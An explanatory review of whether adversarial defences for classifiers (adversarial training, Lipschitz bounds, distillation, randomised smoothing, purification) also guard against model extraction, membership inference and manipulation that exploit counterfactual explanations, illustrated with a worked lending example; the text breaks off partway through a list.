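# Adversarial defences against attacks that exploit counterfactual explanations of classifiers

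## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and the defences in question

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might label a loan application "accept" or "refuse", or a photograph "dog". Developers fit most classifiers to past examples, called the training data, and the finished model can contain millions of numbers whose joint effect nobody can follow by reading them. A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, explains a decision without referring to these numbers. It is a changed version of the input, as close as possible to the original, that the classifier would classify differently. When a lender gives a refused applicant a counterfactual as advice on how to get a better decision, researchers call this recourse, and they call the size of the change its cost.

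Counterfactuals also reveal information about the classifier. Someone who collects enough of them can copy the model or find out whose data trained it, and people with influence over the model can distort the explanations it produces. Computing a counterfactual is nearly the same task as computing an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have worked on defences against adversarial examples for more than a decade, but whether those defences also help against attacks that use explanations is disputed. One view is that they should. Another is that they protect the wrong thing, because they guard the decision but leave the explanation as informative as before. A third is that defences should protect the explanation itself.

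### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their standard example, an applicant learns that she was refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. She finds out what to change or contest without having to understand how the model works.

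Write $x$ for the original input, $h$ for the classifier and $d$ for a measure of distance. The counterfactual is the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x).$$

The solution lies at the decision boundary, where the classifier's decision switches from one class to the other. The usual optimisation software has difficulty with a condition that is either met or not met, so Wachter and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They minimise $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $f$ is the model's score and $y'$ is the target score. They solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the score is close enough to $y'$.

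Take a lender that looks at two features, $a$ and $b$, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. They might be years in the current job and income. The lender accepts an applicant when $3a + 4b$ is at least 5, so its decision boundary is the straight line $3a + 4b = 5$. It refuses an applicant at (0, 0). The closest point on the line is (0.6, 0.8), since 1.8 and 3.2 make 5, and it lies at distance 1 from where the applicant started. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule for a score of the form $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$ that has to reach zero: the smallest change is

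$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

For the lender, $w$ is (3, 4), its squared length is 25, and the applicant's score is −5, so the change is one fifth of (3, 4).

"Closest" depends on the measure of distance. The answer (0.6, 0.8) assumes straight-line distance. If the lender instead adds up the changes to each feature (the Manhattan distance), the best advice becomes (0.33, 1), because $b$ counts for more in the score and should be pushed to its limit first. Wachter and colleagues preferred the Manhattan distance, with each feature divided by its typical spread in the data, because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which produces advice a person can follow. When they used plain squared distance on a set of law students' records, with race coded as 0 or 1, the search returned impossible counterfactuals in which a student's race was 0.3 or −0.4. They had to run the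 search once with race fixed at each permitted value and keep the closer result.

### Adversarial examples

The formula for an adversarial example is almost the same as the one above. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines it as the $x'$ closest to $x$ that the classifier puts in a chosen incorrect class $t$, with every feature staying in its permitted range. With two classes, there is only one incorrect class to choose, so the two problems are the same for an applicant whom the lender has judged correctly. Wachter and colleagues had already noticed the overlap, and called the smallest change that flips an image classifier's decision "a counterfactual by a different name".

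The formula doesn't specify whether the new decision is a mistake. Suppose the applicant at (0, 0) would not repay a loan. If that applicant forges documents to show (0.6, 0.8), the lender wrongly accepts, and the forged application is an adversarial example. If the applicant instead stays in the job and earns more until the true figures are (0.6, 0.8), the lender may well be right to accept, even though the new point and its distance from (0, 0) are the same as in the forgery.

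Much of the research uses a second version of the definition, in which an attack succeeds if any change within a fixed limit causes an error. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, define the attack on image classifiers this way, with a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the alteration $\delta$ so that the picture still looks the same to a person. The size can be the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance between the two images, or the largest change to any one pixel, which is the most common measure in benchmarks. The attacker does not need access to the model. Fenaux and colleagues study attackers who prepare the alteration on a surrogate model of their own and then submit it to the real one. Nearly all of this work concerns images, whereas the data about people who receive counterfactuals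 is mostly tabular.

### How the question arose

People who were building explanations discovered the security problem. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, trained decision trees on two credit datasets, German Credit and one from the credit-scoring firm FICO. A decision tree is a chain of questions, each comparing a feature with a threshold. Because they could see inside the trees, they could write a program that lists every counterfactual for a given applicant. They made it available through a text chat and a voice assistant, and showed it to visitors at a research festival, students and other researchers.

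One of the explanations concerned a refused applicant in the German Credit data. The application would have succeeded if the applicant had had more than £100 in the savings account, if there had been no savings account, or if the account's status had been unknown. An applicant with a little money saved would therefore do better to close the account or not disclose it. Neither step makes the applicant more likely to repay, so following the lender's explanation in this way comes close to producing an adversarial example.

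The other troubling explanation came from the FICO data and had four conditions. The prediction would have been good instead of bad if the person had had

- fewer than 3 instalment accounts with a balance, instead of 3;
- fewer than 3 revolving accounts with a balance, instead of 5;
- no accounts that had been up to 60 days overdue and carried a derogatory mark in the public record, instead of 2;
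- at most 2 loans taken in the past 12 months, instead of 5.

These figures are the tree's own thresholds, and a customer learns four of them by asking one question. Sokol and Flach thought other models would leak different information. For example, they expected a nearest-neighbour classifier, which decides by looking up similar past cases, to reveal training records. They asked how many explanations it would take to steal or game a model, but ran no attack. They concluded that the relationship with adversarial attacks "needs to be addressed before deploying explainable systems".

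Decision trees are especially vulnerable because their boundaries run along exact values of single features, and an explanation in words repeats those values. A counterfactual from a neural network gives a point at the boundary but no rule, so an attacker has to collect more of them. Each one still spares the attacker a search for such a point.

### Who attacks, and why

Three groups of attack are based on these observations. One is model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to queries to build a copy of it, called the surrogate. The most obvious attacker is a competitor, who can pose as a series of customers, submit invented applications and train the surrogate on the decisions and counterfactuals it receives.

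Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. An attacker who already has the record needs only an ordinary customer's access to the model, and the harm falls on the person the record describes. For instance, if the lender trained its model on people who had defaulted, membership alone reveals that the person defaulted, which is damaging.

Manipulation can come from several kinds of attacker. A customer can use an explanation to game the decision, as in the savings-account case. Someone who contributes data can plant records that distort the model and its explanations before any customer uses it. The model's owner can also rig the model so that its explanations look fair to an inspector. This last case is odd for any theory of defence because the owner would have to install the defence.

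Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of any type, including counterfactuals. Thirteen studies covered extraction, nine covered membership inference, and the rest covered reconstruction of private records. The review excluded manipulation of explanations. They criticise researchers for describing an attacker's access only as "black-box", which may mean that the service returns just a decision or that it returns a counterfactual with every answer. They want each study to identify the caller who sends the query, the data subject whose record it is, and the adversary. When the competitor copies the lender's model, the caller is also the adversary, and the invented applications have no data subject. In membership inference, the data subject is someone else, who may never learn of the query.

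### The defences

An adversarial defence is a technique designed to keep a classifier's decisions correct on adversarial examples. Some defences are empirical, meaning they have held up against the attacks tried so far. Others are certified, meaning they come with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter a given decision.

Adversarial training is the best-known empirical defence. It trains the classifier on worst-case altered inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual form,

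$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner problem is the attacker's: find the alteration within the budget that does most damage. The outer problem is the trainer's: choose parameters that keep even this damage small. To solve the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed, and repeats. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift an applicant's total at the lender by at most 0.5. A good applicant with a total of 5.3 gets the loan, but in adversarial training still counts as a failure, and the trainer will try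 to move the line further away.

In 2017 adversarial training gave 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It has improved a good deal since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 186 defended models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, all published between 2018 and 2024, and found that the most robust one for CIFAR-10 scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% on attacked ones. On average, the defended models are 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or similar design, depending on the benchmark. Even so, *Contract And Conquer* (2026) ranks adversarial training first among empirical defences.

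Another approach limits how sharply the model can react to a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, and a smaller constant means a smoother model. The lender's total changes by at most 5 for each unit of distance, so its constant is 5. An applicant who is 5 short of acceptance must therefore move at least 5/5 = 1 to be accepted, which is the distance to the counterfactual found earlier. For networks with one output per class, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the certified radius, within which no alteration can change the decision, as

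$$\frac{M(x, y)}{L\sqrt{2}},$$

where $M$ is the margin by which the winning class leads the runner-up and $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both outputs can move at once. A wide margin proves nothing by itself. If the lender doubled its weights and its threshold, the margin would double to 10 and the constant would double too, and every applicant would stand exactly as far from the line as before.

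Computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general. As *LiST* (2026) explains, designers instead control an upper bound, the product of the constants of the network's layers, and certified defences have usually held it at 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this gives a guarantee, whereas adversarial training does not. The guarantee can still be worthless, because a network with a constant of 1 and tiny margins has correct certificates with a radius close to zero. A related defence that takes less computation penalises large gradients during training, where the gradient is the rate at which the output changes at a particular input. This smooths the model near the training examples but gives no guarantee farther away.

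Defensive distillation was an attempt to get smoothness almost for free. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, started from the last step of a network, which turns a raw score $z_i$ for each class into a probability:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. They trained one network at a high temperature and used its probabilities to relabel the training data, so that an image of a 7 might be labelled "60% a seven, 40% a one". Then they trained a second network of the same design on these labels, also at a high temperature, and ran it at temperature 1. They aimed to shrink the gradients around each input, and the success rate of the attacks known at the time fell from 95% to 0.5%.

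Carlini and Wagner showed that distillation does not prevent adversarial examples. They found that training at temperature 100 and running at temperature 1 inflates the raw scores roughly a hundredfold. This pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradients to zero, so attacks that rely on those gradients fail. When Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores instead, they succeeded on every image, with alterations about as small as an undefended network requires. Distillation had made the decision boundary harder to find but left it about as close to the images as before. It is hard to see how that could help a lender who gives customers counterfactuals, because the lender finds changes that cross the boundary and tells the customer what they are.

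Randomised smoothing works on a finished classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of the input, let the original classifier $f$ decide each copy, and return the commonest answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With two classes, if the winning class has probability $p$, no alteration smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the smoothed decision, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For the lender with $\sigma = 0.5$, about 97.7% of the noisy copies of the applicant at (0, 0) are refused. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is 2, the certified radius is 1, which is also the distance to the line. Cohen and colleagues prove that with a straight boundary, smoothing never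 changes a decision and the certificate always equals the true distance. The lender's counterfactual would therefore stay at (0.6, 0.8). Smoothing moves a counterfactual only where the boundary bends, by evening out the boundary's jagged parts, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes.

Because smoothing makes no assumptions about the underlying network, it worked in 2019 on ImageNet, a set with a thousand classes on which no other certified defence would run. It certified 49% of images there at a radius of 0.5. According to *Contract And Conquer*, it still gives the strongest guarantees. Its drawback has been that each certificate takes thousands of noisy runs, which *RRISE* (2026) replaces with a single pass through a second network that estimates the radius. Smoothing adds noise to the input when the classifier makes a decision, whereas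 differential privacy uses noise to limit how much any one training record can affect what the lender releases.

The remaining defences leave the classifier unchanged and process the input first. Detectors try to recognise altered inputs and reject them. Purification methods try to remove the alteration and pass the result to the classifier. Many recent purification methods use diffusion models, the technology behind image generators. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the procedure, which adds noise to the input up to a chosen level and then uses the diffusion model to remove it. This is intended to produce a clean image by removing the attacker's changes along with the noise.

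Cleaners have had trouble with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues published one called DiffBreak, which makes broad, gradual changes to an image. The cleaner tends to keep these changes because they resemble the natural content of a photograph. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion cleaners fell to 0.0% accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10, while its own newer cleaner did substantially better.

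## The case that adversarial defences should carry over

If a lender generates counterfactuals with the same computation that produces adversarial examples, a defence that interferes with adversarial examples should also interfere with counterfactuals. This argument assumes that the computation is the same and that the interference hurts the attacker. Researchers have worked out the first point in detail, but the second is still largely inference.

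### One search under two names

Wachter and colleagues described DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters an image's class, as a counterfactual by another name. They welcomed the overlap because it let them use the attackers' optimisation methods to produce explanations efficiently, even for very large networks.

They also gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations. Attacks usually spread small changes over many features, but a person wants advice about only a few. And an altered image seems to fall slightly outside the space of real images, so it does not show a possible state of the world.

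Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, rejected both reasons. They wrote the two tasks as the same constrained problem and called them formally equivalent, since a different measure of distance changes the answer but not the kind of problem. They countered the first reason with attacks that change a single pixel, which are as sparse as possible but explain nothing. They countered the second with adversarial images that still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. They argued that the difference lies in whether the features mean something to the person who receives the explanation, as income does and single pixels do not.

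This account supports carrying defences over. If the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples lies in what the features mean to a reader, it lies outside the computation, which is all that an adversarial defence affects. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2021) does distinguish the two formally, by the true label and by how far each may be from the original input, but agrees that one method can produce both.

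### How close the solutions come

Two methods for the same problem can give different answers, because in practice each solves an approximation of it. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore compared the methods people use, in three pairs. They matched the method of Wachter and colleagues, which they call SCFE, with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with DeepFool, since all three follow the model's gradient. They matched C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that searches only among realistic records, with the natural adversarial example (NAE) attack, which has the same restriction.

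For the gradient-based methods they assumed that the model's score is linear, at least near the applicant, and they used straight-line distance throughout. SCFE then minimises

$$(f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert^2,$$

where $s$ is the target score. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the distance and not the error, as it did in the earlier version, so a small $\lambda$ now means that reaching the target matters most. The three solutions, of which DeepFool's is the smallest change given earlier, are

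$$\delta_{\text{SCFE}} = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \delta_{\text{C\&W}} = c\, w,$$

where $c$ is the weight that Carlini and Wagner's attack gives to changing the decision. All three move the applicant along $w$ and differ only in how far they go. With $s = 0$, SCFE's answer approaches DeepFool's as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. It approaches Carlini and Wagner's if $c$ equals $(s - f(x))/\lVert w \rVert^2$.

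DeepFool therefore gives (0.6, 0.8) again for the lender's refused applicant. SCFE with $\lambda = 1$ moves the applicant by 5/26 of (3, 4) instead of 5/25, to about (0.577, 0.769). This is 0.038 short of the line, so the lender would have to lower $\lambda$ further. Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches (0.6, 0.8) with $c = 0.2$. Any larger $c$ leads to the same point, because the penalty vanishes once the applicant reaches the line and going further only adds distance.

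Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved limits on how far apart the answers can be when $\lambda$ is not close to zero. For SCFE and DeepFool the limit is

$$\left\lVert \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{w w^{T}}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2}\right) + \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, I \right\rVert \, \lVert w \rVert,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. At $\lambda = 25$ the lender's counterfactual stops halfway, at (0.3, 0.4), and the limit is 0.5, which is exactly the gap. At $\lambda = 1$ the gap is 0.038 and the limit is 24. Since both features run from 0 to 1, no two applicants can be more than about 1.4 apart, so a limit of 24 rules nothing out. The formula makes allowance for movement at right angles to $w$, which neither method ever makes, and this allowance grows without end as $\lambda$ shrinks. The limit is therefore useless just where the two answers merge, and the case for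 equivalence has to rest on the solutions themselves.

The other pair needs a different argument. C-CHVAE uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks: one compresses a record into a short code and the other rebuilds a record from the code. The method looks for the nearest code whose rebuilt record gets a different decision, so that its counterfactuals resemble real people. If NAE uses the same two networks and no feature is off limits, the two problems are identical. Both searches sample codes at random, however, so their answers can differ, by at most

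$$L\,(r_{\text{C-CHVAE}} + r_{\text{NAE}}),$$

where each $r$ is the distance that one search had to cover among the codes and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the rebuilding network (not of the classifier). This limit follows from the fact that both answers lie near the same applicant. It would hold even if the two methods went in opposite directions.

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression, whose score is linear, and a small neural network on each of three datasets about people: Adult (predicting income from census records), COMPAS (predicting bail decisions for defendants) and German Credit. No answer broke a limit, which the proofs guarantee for the linear models. A better test is whether the methods change the same features. For each person, the researchers ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings,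 which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages for the neural networks, with their range across the three datasets, were as follows.

| Attack | SCFE | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.92–0.98 | 0.67–0.72 |
| DeepFool | 0.93–0.97 | 0.63–0.72 |
| NAE | 0.71–0.74 | 0.98–1.00 |

C-CHVAE and NAE agree almost perfectly partly because both ran on the same autoencoder, so the rest of the table is more informative. There, how closely two methods agree depends more on whether each follows the gradient or searches among realistic records than on whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

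Pawelczyk and colleagues finished by asking how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation, and suggested that robustness research might help people design better counterfactuals. They did not test any defence. They trained all their models in the ordinary way, so their results do not show whether attack methods and counterfactual methods still agree on a robust model.

### From a shared search to shared defences

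The inference from these results has three premises:

1. Producing a counterfactual and producing an adversarial example are both searches for a nearby point across the decision boundary.
2. Adversarial defences make that search harder, or make the point it finds more meaningful.
3. An attacker who depends on the search gains less when it is harder or its result is more meaningful.

It follows that adversarial defences should weaken attacks that use counterfactuals.

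Premise 1 is well supported, at least for gradient-based methods and models that are roughly linear near the applicant. Premise 2 can't be true of every defence and every model. For example, randomised smoothing would not help the lender, whose decision boundary is straight. The premise is more plausible for models with curved boundaries, though most of the evidence concerns images.

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) called robustness a requirement for visual counterfactuals, because an ordinary network changes its decision after invisible alterations to an image. By 2023 there was considerable evidence that attacks on robust classifiers change what an image shows, and *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) noted that this is useful for explanation. Attacks on undefended models still often produce imperceptible noise, according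 to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025). In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), however, all the attacks on two robust ImageNet networks were visible, and the researchers interpreted the results of their own attack as counterfactual explanations. When they allowed any wrong label, the attack produced the one closest in meaning to the original, but they illustrated this with only two images.

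"More meaningful" needs a qualification. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) found that, on CIFAR-10, the features that robust training suppresses overlap largely with features meaningful to people. A robust model is therefore insensitive to some changes that should matter, as well as to noise.

For tabular data, the best recent evidence comes from *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), which applies premise 1. While training a network, they run a counterfactual search from some of the training records. They save the unfinished counterfactual at the last step before any feature has changed by more than a set limit, give it the original record's label, and train on it as an adversarial example. A second penalty uses the finished counterfactuals to push the network towards counterfactuals that resemble real members of the target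 class.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets, including four real tabular datasets. The full method made the networks much more accurate under attack. The adversarial penalty alone gave mixed results but overall made counterfactuals more realistic, especially on the real tabular data. This supports the second half of premise 2.

The evidence for the first half is more mixed. With both penalties, the share of searches that reached the other class fell from 0.99 to 0.68 on Adult and from 1.00 to 0.72 on a dataset of credit-card customers. It did not change on four datasets, and on one of the synthetic ones it rose from 0.51 to 1.00. A longer search also brings the share back up. These figures are for the full method, so we can't tell from them how much harder adversarial training alone would make the search.

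The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least direct evidence. The premise is plausible for an attacker who does the searching, such as a forger looking for the smallest lie that will get a loan. A competitor who collects counterfactuals leaves the search to the lender, so a harder search uses more of the lender's computing time and hinders the competitor only when the search fails. At the failure rate for Adult, about a third of the queries would return no counterfactual, and the competitor could make up the loss by sending 50% more queries.

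The second half of premise 2 gives supporters of the view a better reply. A counterfactual that resembles accepted applicants may lie well inside their region. Suppose the lender advises the applicant at (0, 0) to aim for (0.8, 0.9), where the total is 6. The competitor learns only that the line runs somewhere between the two points, whereas (0.6, 0.8) would have been a point on the line. This is probably the view's best argument about copying. However, it works only if the lender stops returning the closest counterfactual, which lies on the boundary of any classifier, robust or not. The lender would then be asking the applicant to change more.

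### What the view predicts

Model copying is the clearest test of whether adversarial defences carry over. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) built faithful copies of models trained on real data, even with few queries, and the attack in *DualCF* (2022) needed far fewer queries than earlier methods. If the defences do carry over, a competitor who sends the same number of queries to a defended lender and an undefended one should get a less faithful copy of the defended lender's model. The copy should become less faithful as the defence gets stronger, for instance as the trainer raises the budget $\epsilon$ in adversarial training.

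The loss of fidelity should also be greater for a competitor who receives counterfactuals than for one who sees only decisions. If both lose equally, the defended model is harder to imitate in general, and its effect on the search does not explain the loss. Fidelity that stays level or rises would count against the view.

In membership inference, the attacker can request a record's counterfactual and measure its distance from the record. If training has pushed the boundary away from the training records, an unusually distant counterfactual suggests that the record was in the training set. A defence that evens out the boundary should make these distances more alike for members and non-members, bringing the attacker's guesses closer to chance. This prediction is less certain for adversarial training than for other defences, because adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training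 records in particular. If a defence widened the gap in distance between members and non-members, that would count against the view that adversarial defences carry over.

Manipulation by different attackers needs separate treatment. A customer who games a lending decision needs a change that flips it without making repayment more likely, and adversarial defences should reduce the number of small changes that do this.

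Attacks by the model's owner are a harder case. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) showed that a designer can rig a model against several common counterfactual methods, and called for counterfactuals that do not change drastically when the input changes slightly. A smoother model might supply some of this stability, so if adversarial defences carry over, a small Lipschitz constant should make rigging harder. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues tested a similar idea on heat-map explanations in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. If the owner is dishonest, the prediction matters only if someone else, such as a regulator, can require the defence and check that it is in place.

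The case is weakest for planted training records, because they shape the boundary during training, whereas adversarial defences deal with inputs altered afterwards. A defence that smooths the boundary should still help if the records put sharp local bends in it. But if they shift the whole boundary, a lender using the defence will keep producing counterfactuals that are accurate for the wrong boundary.

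## The case that adversarial defences protect the wrong thing

Researchers judge an adversarial defence by how many decisions stay correct when someone alters the inputs. But a competitor who uses counterfactuals to copy a lender's model, or an attacker who uses them to find out whether a record was in the training data, doesn't need any decision to be wrong. A critic can therefore accept that the same search produces both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, and still doubt that a defence against adversarial examples helps against attacks that use counterfactuals.

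### Mistakes and distance

Freiesleben imagines an image classifier that is never wrong. Given a picture of a 3, a search for the closest picture with a different label might return a 9 that looks a lot like the 3. This 9 is a counterfactual, but it can't be an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same objects under different names. Wachter and colleagues and Browne and Swift had suggested that they were.

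Freiesleben's definitions of adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ in two respects. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be the closest input with a different decision, whereas an adversarial example only has to lie within a limit $\epsilon$ that the attacker chooses.

The lender's refused applicant is at (0, 0), and the attacker's limit is 1.25. The lender would accept both (0.6, 0.8), at distance 1, and (0.8, 0.9), at distance 1.2. If the applicant would not repay at either point, both points are adversarial examples, but only (0.6, 0.8) is a counterfactual. If the applicant would repay at both, neither is an adversarial example, but (0.6, 0.8) is still a counterfactual. If the attacker's limit is 0.9, there are no adversarial examples, whether or not the applicant would repay, and (0.6, 0.8) is still a counterfactual.

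In another of Freiesleben's loan examples, the attack does depend on a mistake by the model. A bank's model has learned that people with more pets repay more often, perhaps because pets are expensive. An applicant who falsely claims to own two pets gets the loan without becoming any more creditworthy. Adversarial training could make the model rely less on pets, and the critic should concede this case. The objection is about copying and membership inference, which work just as well on a model that is always right.

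A counterfactual explanation should be close to the original input because a more distant one can include changes that made no difference to the prediction. Freiesleben describes two accepted alternatives that differ only in the applicant's gender, which has no effect on the prediction. Someone who received the farther one would wrongly conclude that gender had counted. The closest counterfactual avoids this error, but it also lies on the decision boundary, so the closeness that makes it an accurate explanation also makes it useful for copying the classifier.

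Mistakes are probably also rarer in the kind of data for which people receive counterfactuals. Freiesleben argues that training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest input with a different label is likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is likely to misclassify it. Tables about people have fewer features, with simpler relationships between them, and models classify unfamiliar records in these tables more accurately. If this is right, the lender's model will classify many of its counterfactuals correctly, leaving few mistakes for a defence to correct.

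### What the guarantee covers

Freiesleben set defences aside as irrelevant to counterfactuals, so this argument goes beyond that paper. A defence's certificate covers only inputs within a set distance of the original, and does not limit what anyone can learn about the boundary beyond that distance. Someone who receives the closest counterfactual, at distance $r$, learns that the decision is the same everywhere closer than $r$ and that it changes at one known point. For instance, the applicant at (0, 0) learns that the lender would refuse every application less than 1 away. An exact counterfactual is therefore also a certificate, and covers a region at least as large as the defence's certificate does.

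A competitor who knows that the lender's boundary is straight can recover all of it from one applicant and that applicant's exact counterfactual, because the shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle. For an applicant at (0, 0) with a counterfactual at (0.6, 0.8), the boundary must be $0.6a + 0.8b = 1$, which is the same line as $3a + 4b = 5$. Suppose adversarial training lowers the threshold from 5 to 4.5, so that good applicants are farther from the line. The counterfactual becomes (0.54, 0.72), and the same construction gives $3a + 4b = 4.5$, so the competitor can copy the defended model exactly with as few queries as before.

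A competitor copying the model doesn't need the advice to work for applicants. Freiesleben distinguishes explanations that hold for the model from those that hold in the world. An applicant who learns that she needs €5,000 more income and one fewer loan may take five years to meet those conditions, and by then the bank may refuse her because of her age or because it uses a different algorithm. The explanation was still true of the model on the day she received it, which is all the competitor needs to copy the model.

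Researchers who classify attacks also keep these goals apart. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate a system's availability, integrity or privacy. The OECD describes it as pairing each category of attack with its own mitigations. Vassilev's slides define an integrity violation as causing incorrect output, which covers adversarial examples, and a privacy compromise as learning about the training data. Oksuz and colleagues apply the same thinking to explanations, and want their review to help model owners avoid "overclaiming defenses whose guarantees do not match the protected asset".

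### What each defence withholds

The provider that computes the counterfactual also owns the model. Freiesleben notes that explainers realistically have full access to the model while attackers usually don't, although researchers have tended to design attacks that need full access and explanation methods that don't. A provider can use gradients, raw scores or, for some kinds of model, an exact solver. It can also use an evolutionary search, which needs only the model's answers. So for each defence, it helps to ask what a competitor still lacks after such a provider has returned a valid counterfactual.

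Adversarial training withholds very little from the competitor. It moves the model's decision boundary, but a counterfactual still shows where the new boundary runs. The training removes some of the places where a trivial change to the input causes an ordinary model to make a mistake. Those mistakes would help a competitor trick the lender, but a competitor who wants to offer loans on the same terms doesn't need them.

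Defensive distillation hides the gradients from outsiders, but the lender can still use the raw scores to search for counterfactuals. If it used the useless gradients instead, the search would fail for genuine applicants as well as for the competitor. Hiding gradients therefore doesn't let the lender give explanations to applicants while refusing them to the competitor.

Under randomised smoothing, customers deal only with the majority vote $g$, which hides the fine detail of the original classifier $f$. But the competitor wants to copy $g$, because $g$ makes the decisions. The counterfactual also has to be valid for $g$, since an applicant who followed one computed from $f$ could still be refused the loan.

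Smoothing makes the counterfactual a slightly less exact guide to the boundary. On the boundary of $g$, the original classifier $f$ accepts half of the noisy copies, so the vote could go either way. A careful lender would move the counterfactual a little further, say until $f$ accepts 60% of the copies. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this puts it $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.6)$, or about 0.13, beyond the lender's line. A competitor who knows $\sigma$ and the 60% rule can subtract the 0.13. If the lender also published the certified radius with each decision, it would reveal information about the distance to the boundary even to customers who received no counterfactual.

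Input detectors examine the applications customers submit, but the sensitive item is the counterfactual the lender sends back. A competitor's invented applications can look ordinary because they don't have to fool the model. A detector might catch a competitor who submits each counterfactual as a new query, as in *DualCF*, but only if the counterfactuals look unlike real records. Some attackers send no queries. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei and Wang (2026) used attacks designed for synthetic data to perform membership inference on a set of counterfactuals, without access to the model that produced them.

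### Why a defence against one risk can raise another

Up to this point the critic has argued only that adversarial defences don't help. They might also do harm. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed cases in which a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to another, and conjectured that overfitting and memorisation lie behind them. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ in the training set $S$, and they measure it as

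$$P_{f \leftarrow A(S)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big] - P_{f \leftarrow A(S \setminus z_i)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

where $A$ is the training procedure. This is the chance that the model gets the record right after training with it, minus the chance after training without it. A value near 1 means that the model knows the answer only because it saw the record.

They name eight factors that influence the two causes:

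- the size of the training set;
- the model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters;
- the length of the data's tail, which grows with the number of classes that have few records;
- the number of features;
- how far the model prefers stable features, which stay reliable when the data change;
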